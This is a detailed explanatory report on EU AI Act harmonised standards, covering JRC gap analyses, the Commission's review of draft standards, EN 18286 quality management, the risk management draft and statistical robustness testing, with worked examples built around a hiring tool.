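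Only three of the 22 standards were irrelevant to the Act, and fourteen scored high or very high on at least one requirement. Five requirements each had at least one standard that scored very high: transparency, human oversight, risk management, quality management, and the combined requirement of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping, no standard scored above high. No standard matched the sub-requirement on whether children might have access to the system.

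ISO/IEC 42001, then still a draft, matched the most sub-requirements of any standard, including both on quality management, yet the Commission later found it unsuitable for Article 17. Both results are possible because the formula gives full marks for a sub-requirement when a standard contains one relevant passage, whether that passage is a binding "shall" or only advice. "Risk" was also a keyword, and searching for it finds the word in both senses. The experts could notice the difference when they read the passages, but the formula deducts nothing for it.

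The method is therefore good at finding subjects that no standard covers, but much weaker at finding other kinds of gap. Even whether a subject appeared to be covered depended on how closely the researchers read the standards. Their first, quicker mapping, based mainly on abstracts, listed no ISO/IEC standard under human oversight, but several scored very high on it in the full-text analysis.

The Commission later requested standards on datasets and logging, two of the three subjects with the weakest scores. The request was not necessarily a response to the study, since Articles 10 and 12 needed standards anyway. Technical documentation, the third subject, did not get a separate standard.

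Two further JRC analyses followed in 2023. In January, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues examined specifications from IEEE, an international engineering association that writes standards, and found that some covered important gaps identified earlier. JTC 21 could have adopted them, because its remit, reproduced on iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* page, includes considering standards from "other relevant organisations". But none of the JTC 21 projects that ETUC listed in December 2025 was an adopted IEEE standard.

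*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023) compared JTC 21's plans with the Act. It concluded that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. It also suggested additions to the scope of those future standards. More than three years later, however, only one of the resulting standards had been cited in the Official Journal.

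### The JRC's 2024 brief

In 2024, after the Act became law, the JRC set out six qualities it expected of harmonised standards. They should address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and cover AI systems and products throughout their life cycle. They should contain clear requirements, not only guidance. They should also apply across sectors as far as possible, keep up with current AI techniques, and fit together. The JRC also warned against too many requirements, especially abstract or open-ended ones, because providers would bear the cost without learning what to do.

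The brief covered each of the ten requested subjects in turn. The table compares its findings with later work. Much of the information on that later work comes from ETUC's reporting in December 2025.

| Subject | What the JRC found missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A method aimed at harm to people, including harm to fundamental rights | A separate European standard, with its annex on fundamental rights left non-binding |
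| Datasets | Data measures tied to the system's identified risks, with evidence that they work | Two European projects, on datasets and bias, with working drafts still due in December 2025 |
| Logging | A minimum set of information to record and criteria for choosing events | A European draft and an international one, ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | Requirements for the content and structure of the information given to deployers | The ISO/IEC taxonomy and a European draft |
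| Human oversight | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing whether they work | A European draft, and international guidance in ISO/IEC 42105 |
| Accuracy | General criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds | Separate European project opened in August 2026; work on computer vision and language systems began earlier |
| Robustness | General criteria for choosing measures and setting test conditions | Separate European project opened in August 2026; an international draft covers statistical methods for neural networks |
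| Cybersecurity | Requirements, where existing work on AI-specific threats was mostly guidance | A European draft, rewritten after a Commission review |
| Quality management | A focus on the product and on the risks the Act addresses | EN 18286, adopted and cited in 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Rules for applying ISO's general assessment methods to AI | A European project, whose editorial team JTC 21 relaunched in late 2025 |

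The JRC made much the same concession about logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, where a standard for all sectors may not be able to prescribe the right measure for every system. Such a standard can still specify how the provider should choose a measure, how to test it and what evidence to keep. For instance, it might not name the correct accuracy metric for an exam-grading tool, but it should set the criteria that the provider's chosen metric has to meet.

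This makes the gaps easier to close, because drafters no longer have to foresee every use of AI. It also means that auditors examine the provider's reasons for choosing a metric or threshold as well as the system's score. People disagree about whether this is enough without numerical limits.

The JRC expected a small number of European standards to contain most of the general requirements and refer to other documents for detail, but JTC 21's overall programme has grown. The JRC counted 37 activities in 2024, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 activities under way and 15 published standards. The Luxembourg list of July 2026 had 53 entries. These counts may use different rules, and most of the entries are supporting documents. Still, providers have more texts to sort through, and drafters have more cross-references to keep consistent.

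### The February 2025 review

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. About a dozen officials from its digital department and the JRC read and commented on the drafts, according to the Commission's reply later that year to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman was looking into the transparency of AI standardisation after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation.

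The officials found three main problems in the drafts: the level of detail in the technical requirements, the interplay between standards, and the standards' structure and scope. The reply does not state whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed, or which drafts had which problem. Vagueness seems more likely, given the criteria the officials applied.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, presented the outcome positively, saying in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025) that the review had produced a "shared understanding of remaining gaps". His slides, from May 2025, showed most public enquiries starting from the third quarter of that year. Of the standards written for the Commission's request, only the one on quality management reached enquiry in 2025, at the end of October. At the committee's November meeting, Commission representatives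 blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and ETUC noted that the datasets project needed more contributions.

The evidence that the standards are becoming more detailed is mixed. In its new request of June 2025, the Commission called for objectively verifiable criteria, and JTC 21 wrote more specific clauses into some drafts, such as the logging clause on irreversible harm. But to finish the risk management standard sooner, the working group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up again in a separate project in 2026. Such a catalogue could give providers concrete risks to look for, so the deadline seems to have limited how detailed the standard could be.

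JTC 21 has done more to address how the standards work together. Its technical coherence forum, which includes Commission officials, looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across the working groups. Members follow specific examples from one project to another to check that each provision ends up in the right standard. The planned technical report on how the standards fit together will help less because, according to StandICT.eu's summary, it will contain neither requirements nor guidance. It can help a provider find the right standard but can't resolve a contradiction between two standards.

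The most visible change came when JTC 21 divided the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, into separate parts for each subject, which at least makes it easier to see which text supports which article. The division came more than a year after the review, and the available accounts do not establish that the review caused it. Scope took longer to settle. In December 2025, ten months after the review, the working group on risk management was still clarifying which entities its standard applied to, while working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text.

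### The checklist behind the review

The officials used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for outside consultants who assess harmonised standards. The Commission decided to rely on its own staff for the AI standards, with support from the JRC, and plans to apply the same checklist in its final assessments. Several of its criteria bear directly on the gaps:

- The requirements are coherent with EU legislation.
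- The standard neither interprets the law nor repeats it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that they can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not a company's competence or resources.

If a draft standard requires the provider to test a system "with suitable data", two laboratories could choose different data, reach opposite results and both claim to have followed the standard. To remove this arbitrary choice, the drafters would have to state how to select the data. They would also have to state which conditions a laboratory must control and record so that another laboratory can repeat the test.

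The criterion about products works similarly. "An experienced engineer shall review the system" is a requirement about the company's staff, and a bad system might pass the review. "The system shall alert the operator when an input falls outside its tested range" is a requirement about the system, which anyone with the right equipment can test.

These criteria suit requirements for products such as lifts or toys better than some parts of the AI Act. Article 17 covers the provider's organisation, so a quality management standard has to set requirements for a company. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, so it must have allowed for the difference. The JRC itself wanted the conformity assessment standard to include competence criteria for assessors, which the checklist would exclude if applied literally.

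The ban on interpreting the law is also difficult to combine with the ban on arbitrary choices. If drafters repeat Article 15's phrase, an "appropriate" level of robustness, they leave the choice to the provider, but if they replace it with a number, they have arguably interpreted the law. Under the JRC's approach, they can avoid both problems by specifying how to work out the appropriate level from the system's intended use and risks. Some drafts still simply repeat the law. For example, the first binding clause of the May 2026 logging draft restates most of Article 12, which is difficult to reconcile with the checklist unless the more specific clauses that follow make up for the repetition.

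### The review of the cybersecurity draft

The Commission's separate review of the cybersecurity draft later in 2025 prompted a comprehensive rewrite. ETUC's account does not list the improvements the Commission wanted, but the JRC's brief gives a good idea of what officials expected from such a standard.

Existing security standards, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family, help protect the computers and networks on which an AI system runs. They are less useful against attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoning the training data, tampering with the model, crafting inputs that mislead it, or extracting confidential information from it. The JRC accepted that new threats appear too quickly for a standard to prescribe every defence, so it wanted standards to require a security risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, with specific objectives that the provider verifies through testing. Most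 of these objectives should apply to the whole system, because defences inside a model can't be expected to work perfectly. If an altered picture can still fool an image classifier, for example, the surrounding system might require a second check before acting on the result.

The drafting team aimed to issue the new version before Christmas 2025 and to finish resolving comments by the end of January 2026. The draft that iTeh Standards lists dates from mid-2026. Of the Commission's findings, this one is most clearly linked to a change in a particular text.

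The cybersecurity team could not coordinate the standards just by rewriting its own, however. The JRC had asked for the standards on cybersecurity, data quality and robustness to be closely coordinated and to refer to one another. In December 2025, while the cybersecurity team was redrafting, the working draft on datasets was still to come.

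## Governance: whose risk is managed, and for whom

The disagreement over the word "risk" was one of the reasons the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17, which was the clearest consequence of any gap that European bodies found.

### Two concepts of risk

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and the effect can be good or bad, so an unexpectedly large profit also counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying this approach to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same concept in its requirements for an AI management system.

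Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For high-risk systems, the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition doesn't refer to the provider's aims or count possible gains as risks. The scope of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management, excludes "managing risk faced by organizations".

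The same fault can rank very differently under the two concepts. Suppose a retail chain builds a tool to screen job applications and uses it only in-house. The chain counts as a provider because the Act covers systems that an organisation builds for its own use. The tool saves €500,000 a year in recruiters' time. Each year 20,000 people apply for 300 jobs, and 4,000 of them are qualified. But the tool treats career breaks as missing experience and wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year, most of them parents returning to work. The chain also knows that it might fail for a week before Christmas, when the shops need temporary staff.

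| | Wrongful rejections | A week's failure before Christmas |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the chain's objectives | 10% chance of a €200,000 discrimination claim, an expected loss of €20,000 | 20% chance of losing €300,000 in sales, an expected loss of €60,000 |
| Harm to people | Almost certain: 200 people a year lose the chance of a job, possibly through discrimination | Unlikely and mild: applicants wait a week longer |

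If the chain considers only its own finances, it will fix the Christmas problem first. It might never fix the fault that wrongly rejects applicants, since 3,800 qualified applicants remain for 300 jobs and the savings far exceed the expected cost of a claim. Under the Act's definition, the wrongful rejections come first and the savings don't count.

The remedies also differ. ISO 31000 lets an organisation share a risk through contracts or insurance. If the chain insures itself against discrimination claims, its own risk falls, but the tool still rejects the same 200 people.

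A conscientious company could make fair hiring one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 encourages this. The standard requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when they assess risk. Wrongful rejections would then rank higher among the company's risks, but how much higher would depend on the weight it gave to fairness compared with cost. Under the AI Act, the company cannot choose to disregard applicants' rights.

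### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit Article 17

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in its reply that it found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and because the standard has a different overall objective. The difference in objective would have remained a problem even if ISO and IEC had changed their definition of risk.

*EN 18286*, a slide presentation for the British standards body BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), explains the difference in objective by what an auditor examines. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor examines whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly. Article 17 requires a management system that keeps each of the provider's high-risk systems in line with the Act. According to the presentation's comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, for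 reporting serious incidents or for communicating with authorities. An organisation can also leave out some of the standard's data management controls, whereas Article 17 makes data management compulsory.

Following the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, still prepares an organisation for much of the European one. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two as high on leadership, planning, staff competence, documentation and internal review. BSI sells certification services for AI management, so it has an interest in telling clients that their existing work remains useful, but the enquiry draft of the European standard supports the claim. Its clause on documenting faults is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001, and several others are modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001 clauses. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, similarly advises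 that most organisations can adapt their existing management systems rather than rebuild them.

Unlike the European standard for providers, ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to organisations that only use AI. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC asked their members to comment on adopting it as a European standard, although ETUC stressed that nobody intended it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. If it is adopted, a company could therefore be certified to a standard with "EN" in its name without gaining a presumption of conformity.

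### What EN 18286 requires

ETUC reported that the draft of EN 18286 fell short of the required approval at the enquiry, both in the number of national members in favour and in votes weighted by population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. The standard therefore had to go to a formal vote, and members approved a revised text in June 2026. The October 2025 enquiry draft shows how the standard works, though the drafters added or renumbered some clauses before adoption.

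In CEN-CENELEC's draft, "quality" means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The retail chain may therefore be satisfied with a screening tool that has poor quality under the draft's definition.

The approved scope, given in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers organisations that provide AI systems in any sector but is aimed primarily at providers of high-risk systems. Other providers can use the standard, with less benefit. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the standard's clauses for a provider without high-risk systems, and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16% depend on legal duties that the provider doesn't have. If quality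 means meeting the Act's requirements, people learn very little from a quality certificate held by a provider to which few of those requirements apply.

The structure follows Article 17(1), which lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. The table groups them and gives the main requirements of the enquiry draft.

| Article 17(1) | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (e) | Compliance strategy and technical specifications | Record how it meets each essential requirement |
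| (b)–(d) | Design, development and testing | Set verifiable requirements for each system and test against them |
| (f) | Data management | Set procedures covering data from acquisition to destruction or archiving |
| (g) | Risk management | Run a risk management system throughout the system's life |
| (h) | Monitoring after sale | Monitor each system until it is no longer in use |
| (i) | Serious incidents | Report within two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other incidents |
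| (j), (k) | Communication and records | Keep documents ready for authorities and notified bodies |
| (l), (m) | Resources and accountability | Vet suppliers and assign a specific role to approve risk controls |

The draft's Annex ZA limits the presumption of conformity. For risk management, the presumption depends on the provider having a system that complies with Article 9, and the standard meant to show how to comply is still a draft. The annex also marks as "Not covered" Article 17(2), which lets providers scale their quality management to the size of their organisation. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith explains that the drafters tried to avoid requirements unsuitable for small firms but set none by company size. A small firm that simplifies a procedure must therefore defend that decision itself. This is a little surprising, since Small Business Standards, the European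 body for small firms in standardisation, leads the working group responsible for the text.

In another respect, the annex goes further than expected by listing the first sentence of Article 11(1), the duty to draw up technical documentation before sale. Article 11 is one of the essential requirements, so if the adopted annex keeps this entry, the standard directly supports at least one of them.

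### The evidence a provider must keep

The provider needs two sets of documents. The first describes the management system and applies to all the AI systems under it. It includes the quality policy, measurable objectives, procedures, responsibilities and proof that staff are competent. The second is specific to each AI system and includes its requirements and specifications, test plans, results, instructions for use and technical documentation. The provider must be able to link every version of a system to its documents, so that an authority doesn't examine the file for one version while people are using another.

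The draft is most specific about testing. Test plans must describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test. The provider chooses the criteria for accepting a result, but the plan must state them as "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures".

For the chain's hiring tool, an auditor might find a requirement that applicants with equal skills receive equal scores whether or not they have taken a career break. The test plan would state the largest acceptable difference in scores. If the tool failed the test, the chain would have to record the cause, the correction and whether the correction worked. It would also have to check whether other systems under the same management had the same fault. But if the chain had never thought of career breaks, the file could look complete without mentioning them.

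### How the standard treats fundamental rights

One stated purpose of the management system is to protect fundamental rights. Top management must assign responsibility for ensuring that risk management addresses these rights. Under the draft's definition of severity, a provider assessing a risk to rights is to consider how many people the harm affects, whether it is reversible, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The wrongful rejections would count as severe on most of these factors.

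Consulting the people affected is a weaker duty. The draft says only that the provider "should consider" it during design and validation, and the annex on how to consult is informative, not binding. In an example about AI for managing or recruiting workers, the draft calls consultation of workers and their representatives "essential". But the example illustrates a recommendation, so the chain could skip the consultation and still claim to follow the standard.

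The draft's wording is stronger for the provider's monitoring after sale, which "shall" draw on feedback from sources that include affected people. The chain could therefore build the tool without speaking to any applicants, but would have to seek their feedback once the tool was in use. Consulting them earlier would be more useful, because returning parents could have pointed out the problem with career breaks before the tool rejected anyone.

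### Links to the other standards

EN 18286 is the central standard linking the others, but the draft has no normative references, so no other document forms part of its requirements. A provider can meet an essential requirement by using a cited harmonised standard, common specifications from the Commission, another standard or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a fall detector maker that develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment.

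With the last two options, the provider must justify its choice and supply objective evidence that it meets the requirement. This meant EN 18286 could be adopted before the other standards were ready. A provider can also follow the only cited AI standard while using its own methods for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

### The draft on risk management

EN 18286 requires a risk management system but leaves most of its content to prEN 18228. The process in that draft starts with the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares each risk with criteria it has set. It then reduces the risks, tests the system, evaluates the remaining risk, and reviews that evaluation as it receives information from the system's use.

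The draft distinguishes between a hazard, a hazardous situation and a harm. In the hiring tool, the hazard is the way the tool scores career breaks. A hazardous situation arises when a returning parent applies and the recruiter sees only the tool's shortlist. The harm is the unfair rejection. Separating the three shows more than one place in the chain to intervene, since the scoring could be corrected or recruiters could read a sample of the rejected applications.

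Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft AI standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has an almost identical sentence, and other parts of the draft are also based on it. The approach is easier to apply to medical devices, where a manufacturer can often compare its complication rate with that of existing treatments. There is no accepted rate for wrongly rejecting job applicants. The draft has annexes on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights and on the evidence behind such criteria, but both are informative, meaning they contain no requirements.

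Article 9 leaves open who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft's introduction gives the task to the provider, who must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Residual risk, which is what remains after the provider's safety measures, has to be acceptable at two levels. The provider evaluates it first for each risk and then for the whole system. The draft has a separate process for setting the criteria at each level, which is useful because small risks can add up. Suppose the chain decides that no single fault may wrongly reject more than 1% of qualified applicants. Five faults that each reject a different 0.9% would all pass, but together they would reject 180 of the 4,000 qualified applicants, almost as many as the original fault. An overall criterion can catch this if the chain sets it strictly enough. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm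 under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the London School of Economics repository, argues that further guidance is needed to keep the Act's proportionate safeguards effective as technology changes.

The working group finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. The draft then took most of 2026 to go through enquiry. In Greece, the comment period on CEN-CENELEC's draft ran from 7 May to 30 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as the close of the European enquiry. Germany's two-month comment period on the text did not open until 11 September.

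Providers looking for concrete risks to check may have to rely on a separate document. Portail Qualité lists a checklist for AI risk management, but it is planned as a technical report, so providers won't have to use it.

### The draft on conformity assessment

prEN 18285 is about checking the result. According to an annex of the quality management draft, which misnumbers it as prEN 18284, an assessor uses the provider's quality management documents as evidence and evaluates whether the provider really carries out the required processes. The technical documentation for each AI system forms the basis of the assessment.

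The standard matters even without an outside assessor, because most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Without common rules, the retail chain could decide both how strict its tool has to be and how hard to look for failures. JTC 21 published a technical report on AI conformity assessment in 2024, but it is not binding.

### Paperwork or safe products?

Critics say management standards certify paperwork. An auditor checks that a company has procedures and follows them, but a company can do both and still make a bad product. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was auditing its quality system. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits,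 although they had to act on signs of a problem.

PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, and any system of checks would struggle to prevent that. The objection is more troubling when providers are honest. For example, the chain could set a lenient limit for wrongful rejections, test the tool properly against it, and file the results. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), EN 18286 turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". But verifying that the chain followed its process would not show that the limit was reasonable.

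Supporters can reply that good processes catch faults that nobody anticipated when writing a fixed test, since an AI system can receive new kinds of input after it is sold. If the chain started using its tool to hire warehouse staff, applicants with seasonal work histories might score badly. A test designed for hiring shop assistants would miss this, but a provider that monitored results and investigated complaints could find the problem, correct it and check its other systems. The standard also requires reproducible tests of each AI system, so it covers more than the provider's procedures.

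This reply is right about faults that leave a trace, but wrongful rejections often leave none. Applicants rarely learn why they failed, and recruiters see how the people they hired turned out but not how the rejected ones would have done. Few complaints would arrive, and monitoring could show no problem for years. A tester would find the fault in an afternoon by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break and comparing the scores.

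A provider therefore needs both, and the law is written on that assumption. According to the JRC, compliance rests on a quality management system and a conformity assessment before sale. The standard for the process is ready, but those on accuracy and robustness, the subjects that most need tests of the system itself, are still in development.

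## Robustness: stable performance under which disturbances

To test a system for robustness, a provider has to choose a measure of performance, a set of disturbances and the largest loss of performance it will tolerate. Let *P*₀ be the system's performance in ordinary conditions and *P*(*d*) its performance under a disturbance *d*. The system is robust if

*P*₀ − *P*(*d*) ≤ *ε* for every disturbance *d* in the set *D*

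where *ε* is the tolerated loss. Suppose the retail chain's hiring tool assesses 95% of applications correctly when applicants upload a clean digital CV. The chain tolerates a loss of five percentage points, and its set *D* consists of scanned pages, typing errors and unusual layouts. The tool then has to assess at least 90% of applications correctly under each of these. Even if it does, the chain still knows nothing about translated CVs, because it left them out of *D*.

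The words "for every" make the test stricter than one based on the average loss. If a tool loses one point under each of four disturbances and 16 points under a fifth, its average loss is four points, which is within the tolerance, but applicants whose CVs fall into the fifth group still face the 16-point loss.

The usual definition in international standards leaves all of these choices open. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical tests for neural networks, describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2025). No system could do this, and the draft treats the phrase as a general goal. It requires organisations to document the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions they are testing against.

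### Accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity

Accuracy is how often a system is right, whereas robustness is how well its performance holds up under disturbances. A hiring tool that rejects everyone is perfectly stable, because it gives the same output for a clean CV and a scanned one, but it is useless. The tool whose accuracy drops less is also not always the better one. If one tool falls from 98% to 93% on scanned CVs and another falls from 80% to 79%, applicants with scanned CVs are still better off with the first. A provider therefore needs to set a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far it may drop.

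Reliability is broader than robustness, and ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems treats robustness as one part of it. For example, a server that crashes every week under normal conditions is unreliable.

Cybersecurity deals with deliberate attacks on a system. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker alters an input to cause an error. But an attacker who extracts confidential training data from a model may leave its performance unchanged, so a robustness test would not detect the theft. Robustness also covers disturbances that involve no attacker, such as a dirty camera lens, which can ruin performance.

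Researchers call a disturbance natural if it arises by itself, like noise or bad weather, and adversarial if somebody designs it to cause an error. The two kinds need different tests. In its guide to robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that detects false reports. The provider picks equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, changes 5% of the words at random, and checks how much the output varies. The agency is most concerned about true reports that the system labels false, because nobody would then deal with them properly.

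Suppose each altered version of a report has an independent 1% chance of changing the system's result. The system would look 99% stable in a random test, but an attacker who could try 300 versions of one report would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that changes the result (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Stability under random changes is therefore weak evidence of resistance to deliberate ones.

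### What Article 15 asks for and leaves open

Article 15 covers robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of all three and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 extends this duty to robustness and cybersecurity.

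Paragraph 4, the main provision on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment. The provider can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Recital 75, which AESIA quotes, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets an anomaly or leaves its predetermined limits. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from its own shortlists could reinforce an early mistake.

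The article doesn't specify a performance measure, a set of disturbances or a tolerated loss, so it leaves every term of the definition open. Its two standards of effort can also conflict. If the chain could raise its tool's score on scanned CVs from 92% to 94% by doubling its costs, 92% might be "appropriate" under paragraph 1, but 94% would clearly be possible under paragraph 4.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, addresses adversarial inputs, but the ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to them as a kind of robustness. A provider that follows the draft may therefore collect evidence for two paragraphs under the heading of robustness.

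### Robustness of what, and to what

Roberta Tamponi and three colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a provider has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"), because robustness is not a fixed property of a system.

The first choice matters because performance measures can move in opposite directions. Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Tamponi and colleagues note that a shop may care more about recall, accepting false alerts if its camera system catches most shoplifters. Suppose that in good light the system catches 90 of 100 thefts and raises 60 false alerts, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. In poor light it catches 50 of 100 and raises ten false alerts. Precision rises to 83% but recall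 falls to 50%, so a provider that reported only precision could present a serious failure as an improvement.

The second choice depends on which disturbances the system is likely to meet. A developer of self-driving cars has to worry about adversarial attacks, but an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus may not. A requirement such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague, since a model can work on new data from its own field but fail completely on data from another.

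*Lost in Vagueness* identifies three factors that should guide these choices:

- Use case: the field, the task and the conditions of use. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes.
- Data: their amount, quality and type. Developers can test images with blur or noise, whereas text needs changes to letters, words or sentences. Poor training data can also make a model look more robust than it is, because the developer has tested it only against weak attacks.
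- Model: its design and training. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a neural network, can improve accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much the details matter. Both classifiers detect disease with convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
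|---|---|---|
| Images | Slides of stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and a US dataset |
| Disturbance | Six kinds of adversarial attack, at three strengths | Different patients and data sources |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and the attacks' success rate | AUROC before and after |

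Both studies used AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The kidney study tested resistance to attack and the tuberculosis study tested performance in another country, so a good result in one would not show robustness to the disturbance tested in the other.

The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests for similar systems, but those tests may be incomplete. A kidney cancer classifier will also receive slides from unfamiliar laboratories, and an attacker could also alter an X-ray. Every test of a medical image classifier may therefore need to include some of the same disturbances, plus others specific to its use.

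If the provider decides which disturbances are relevant in a given context, it can leave out the ones its system handles badly. An auditor needs to see why the provider excluded a disturbance, which makes the risk analysis under Article 9 important for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues go further and propose sector-specific standards beneath the general ones.

### What each kind of test can prove

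The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main set of international standards on testing neural networks for robustness. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods.

Formal methods can prove mathematically that a decision will stay the same under a defined range of disturbances. Suppose a simple model calculates a score by doubling one input and subtracting another, and an applicant's score is 0.5 above the cut-off. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so no permitted change can reverse the decision, even one that nobody has tested. For a neural network, one method calculates such ranges layer by layer. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the real ones, so the method may fail to prove that a decision is robust even when it is.

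The proof also applies only to the region that the tester has described. In AESIA's example, the tester can check that a classifier still recognises a car when its picture is rotated by five degrees, but the result does not extend to other pictures. Some disturbances, such as "an unusual CV layout", are also harder to write as a formula than a rotation is. Part 2 covers formal methods. It is available internationally, but according to *Lost in Vagueness*, Europe had not adopted it by late 2025.

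Statistical methods estimate performance from a sample. They can cover a much wider range of conditions than a proof, and they can turn up examples of failure, but they can't rule out a failure among untested inputs. Part 3 covers these methods, and its draft includes two that a provider could use directly:

- Performance drop: the tester measures performance in expected and unexpected conditions and compares the two.
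- Targeted tests: the tester makes a specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a web address to a message, and counts how often the system responds wrongly.

Another group of methods estimates the probability that a system will violate a robustness requirement, including through rare events. The draft also describes methods based on the geometry of a model's data or outputs, but recommends using them only to compare models. A provider could use them to choose the more robust of two models, but both might still be inadequate.

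Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for instance driving a prototype through snow. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a formula or dataset. But another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the snow conditions or the expert's judgement.

These methods complement each other, but the series covers only neural networks. A company might use a decision tree to assess loan applications, with a branch at an annual income of €30,000. An error of €20 could then reverse the decision for someone near that threshold. The performance-drop test would work on this system because it needs only inputs and outputs, but the provider would be using a method from a standard whose scope excludes its product. AESIA also applies stability to rule-based systems, decision trees and statistical models.

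### When 92% is enough

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system passes if its measured loss or failure rate is below a threshold that the organisation set before the test. Setting the threshold first prevents the provider from adjusting it to fit the result. But the draft doesn't prescribe a number of test cases or require a margin of error, and either can determine whether a system passes.

Suppose the chain declares that its hiring tool will handle at least 90% of scanned CVs correctly. It tests 400, and the tool handles 368 correctly, or 92%. Another 400 CVs would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of cases, is:

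*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Correct cases | Measured rate | 95% interval | Measured rate above 90%? | Lower bound above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 368 of 400 | 92% | 89.3% to 94.7% | Yes | No |
| 1,840 of 2,000 | 92% | 90.8% to 93.2% | Yes | Yes |

With 400 cases, the tool passes if the rule uses the measured rate and fails if the rule uses the lower bound. With 2,000 cases, it passes under both rules. A standard must therefore state the decision rule and the sample size, or two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same 400 results.

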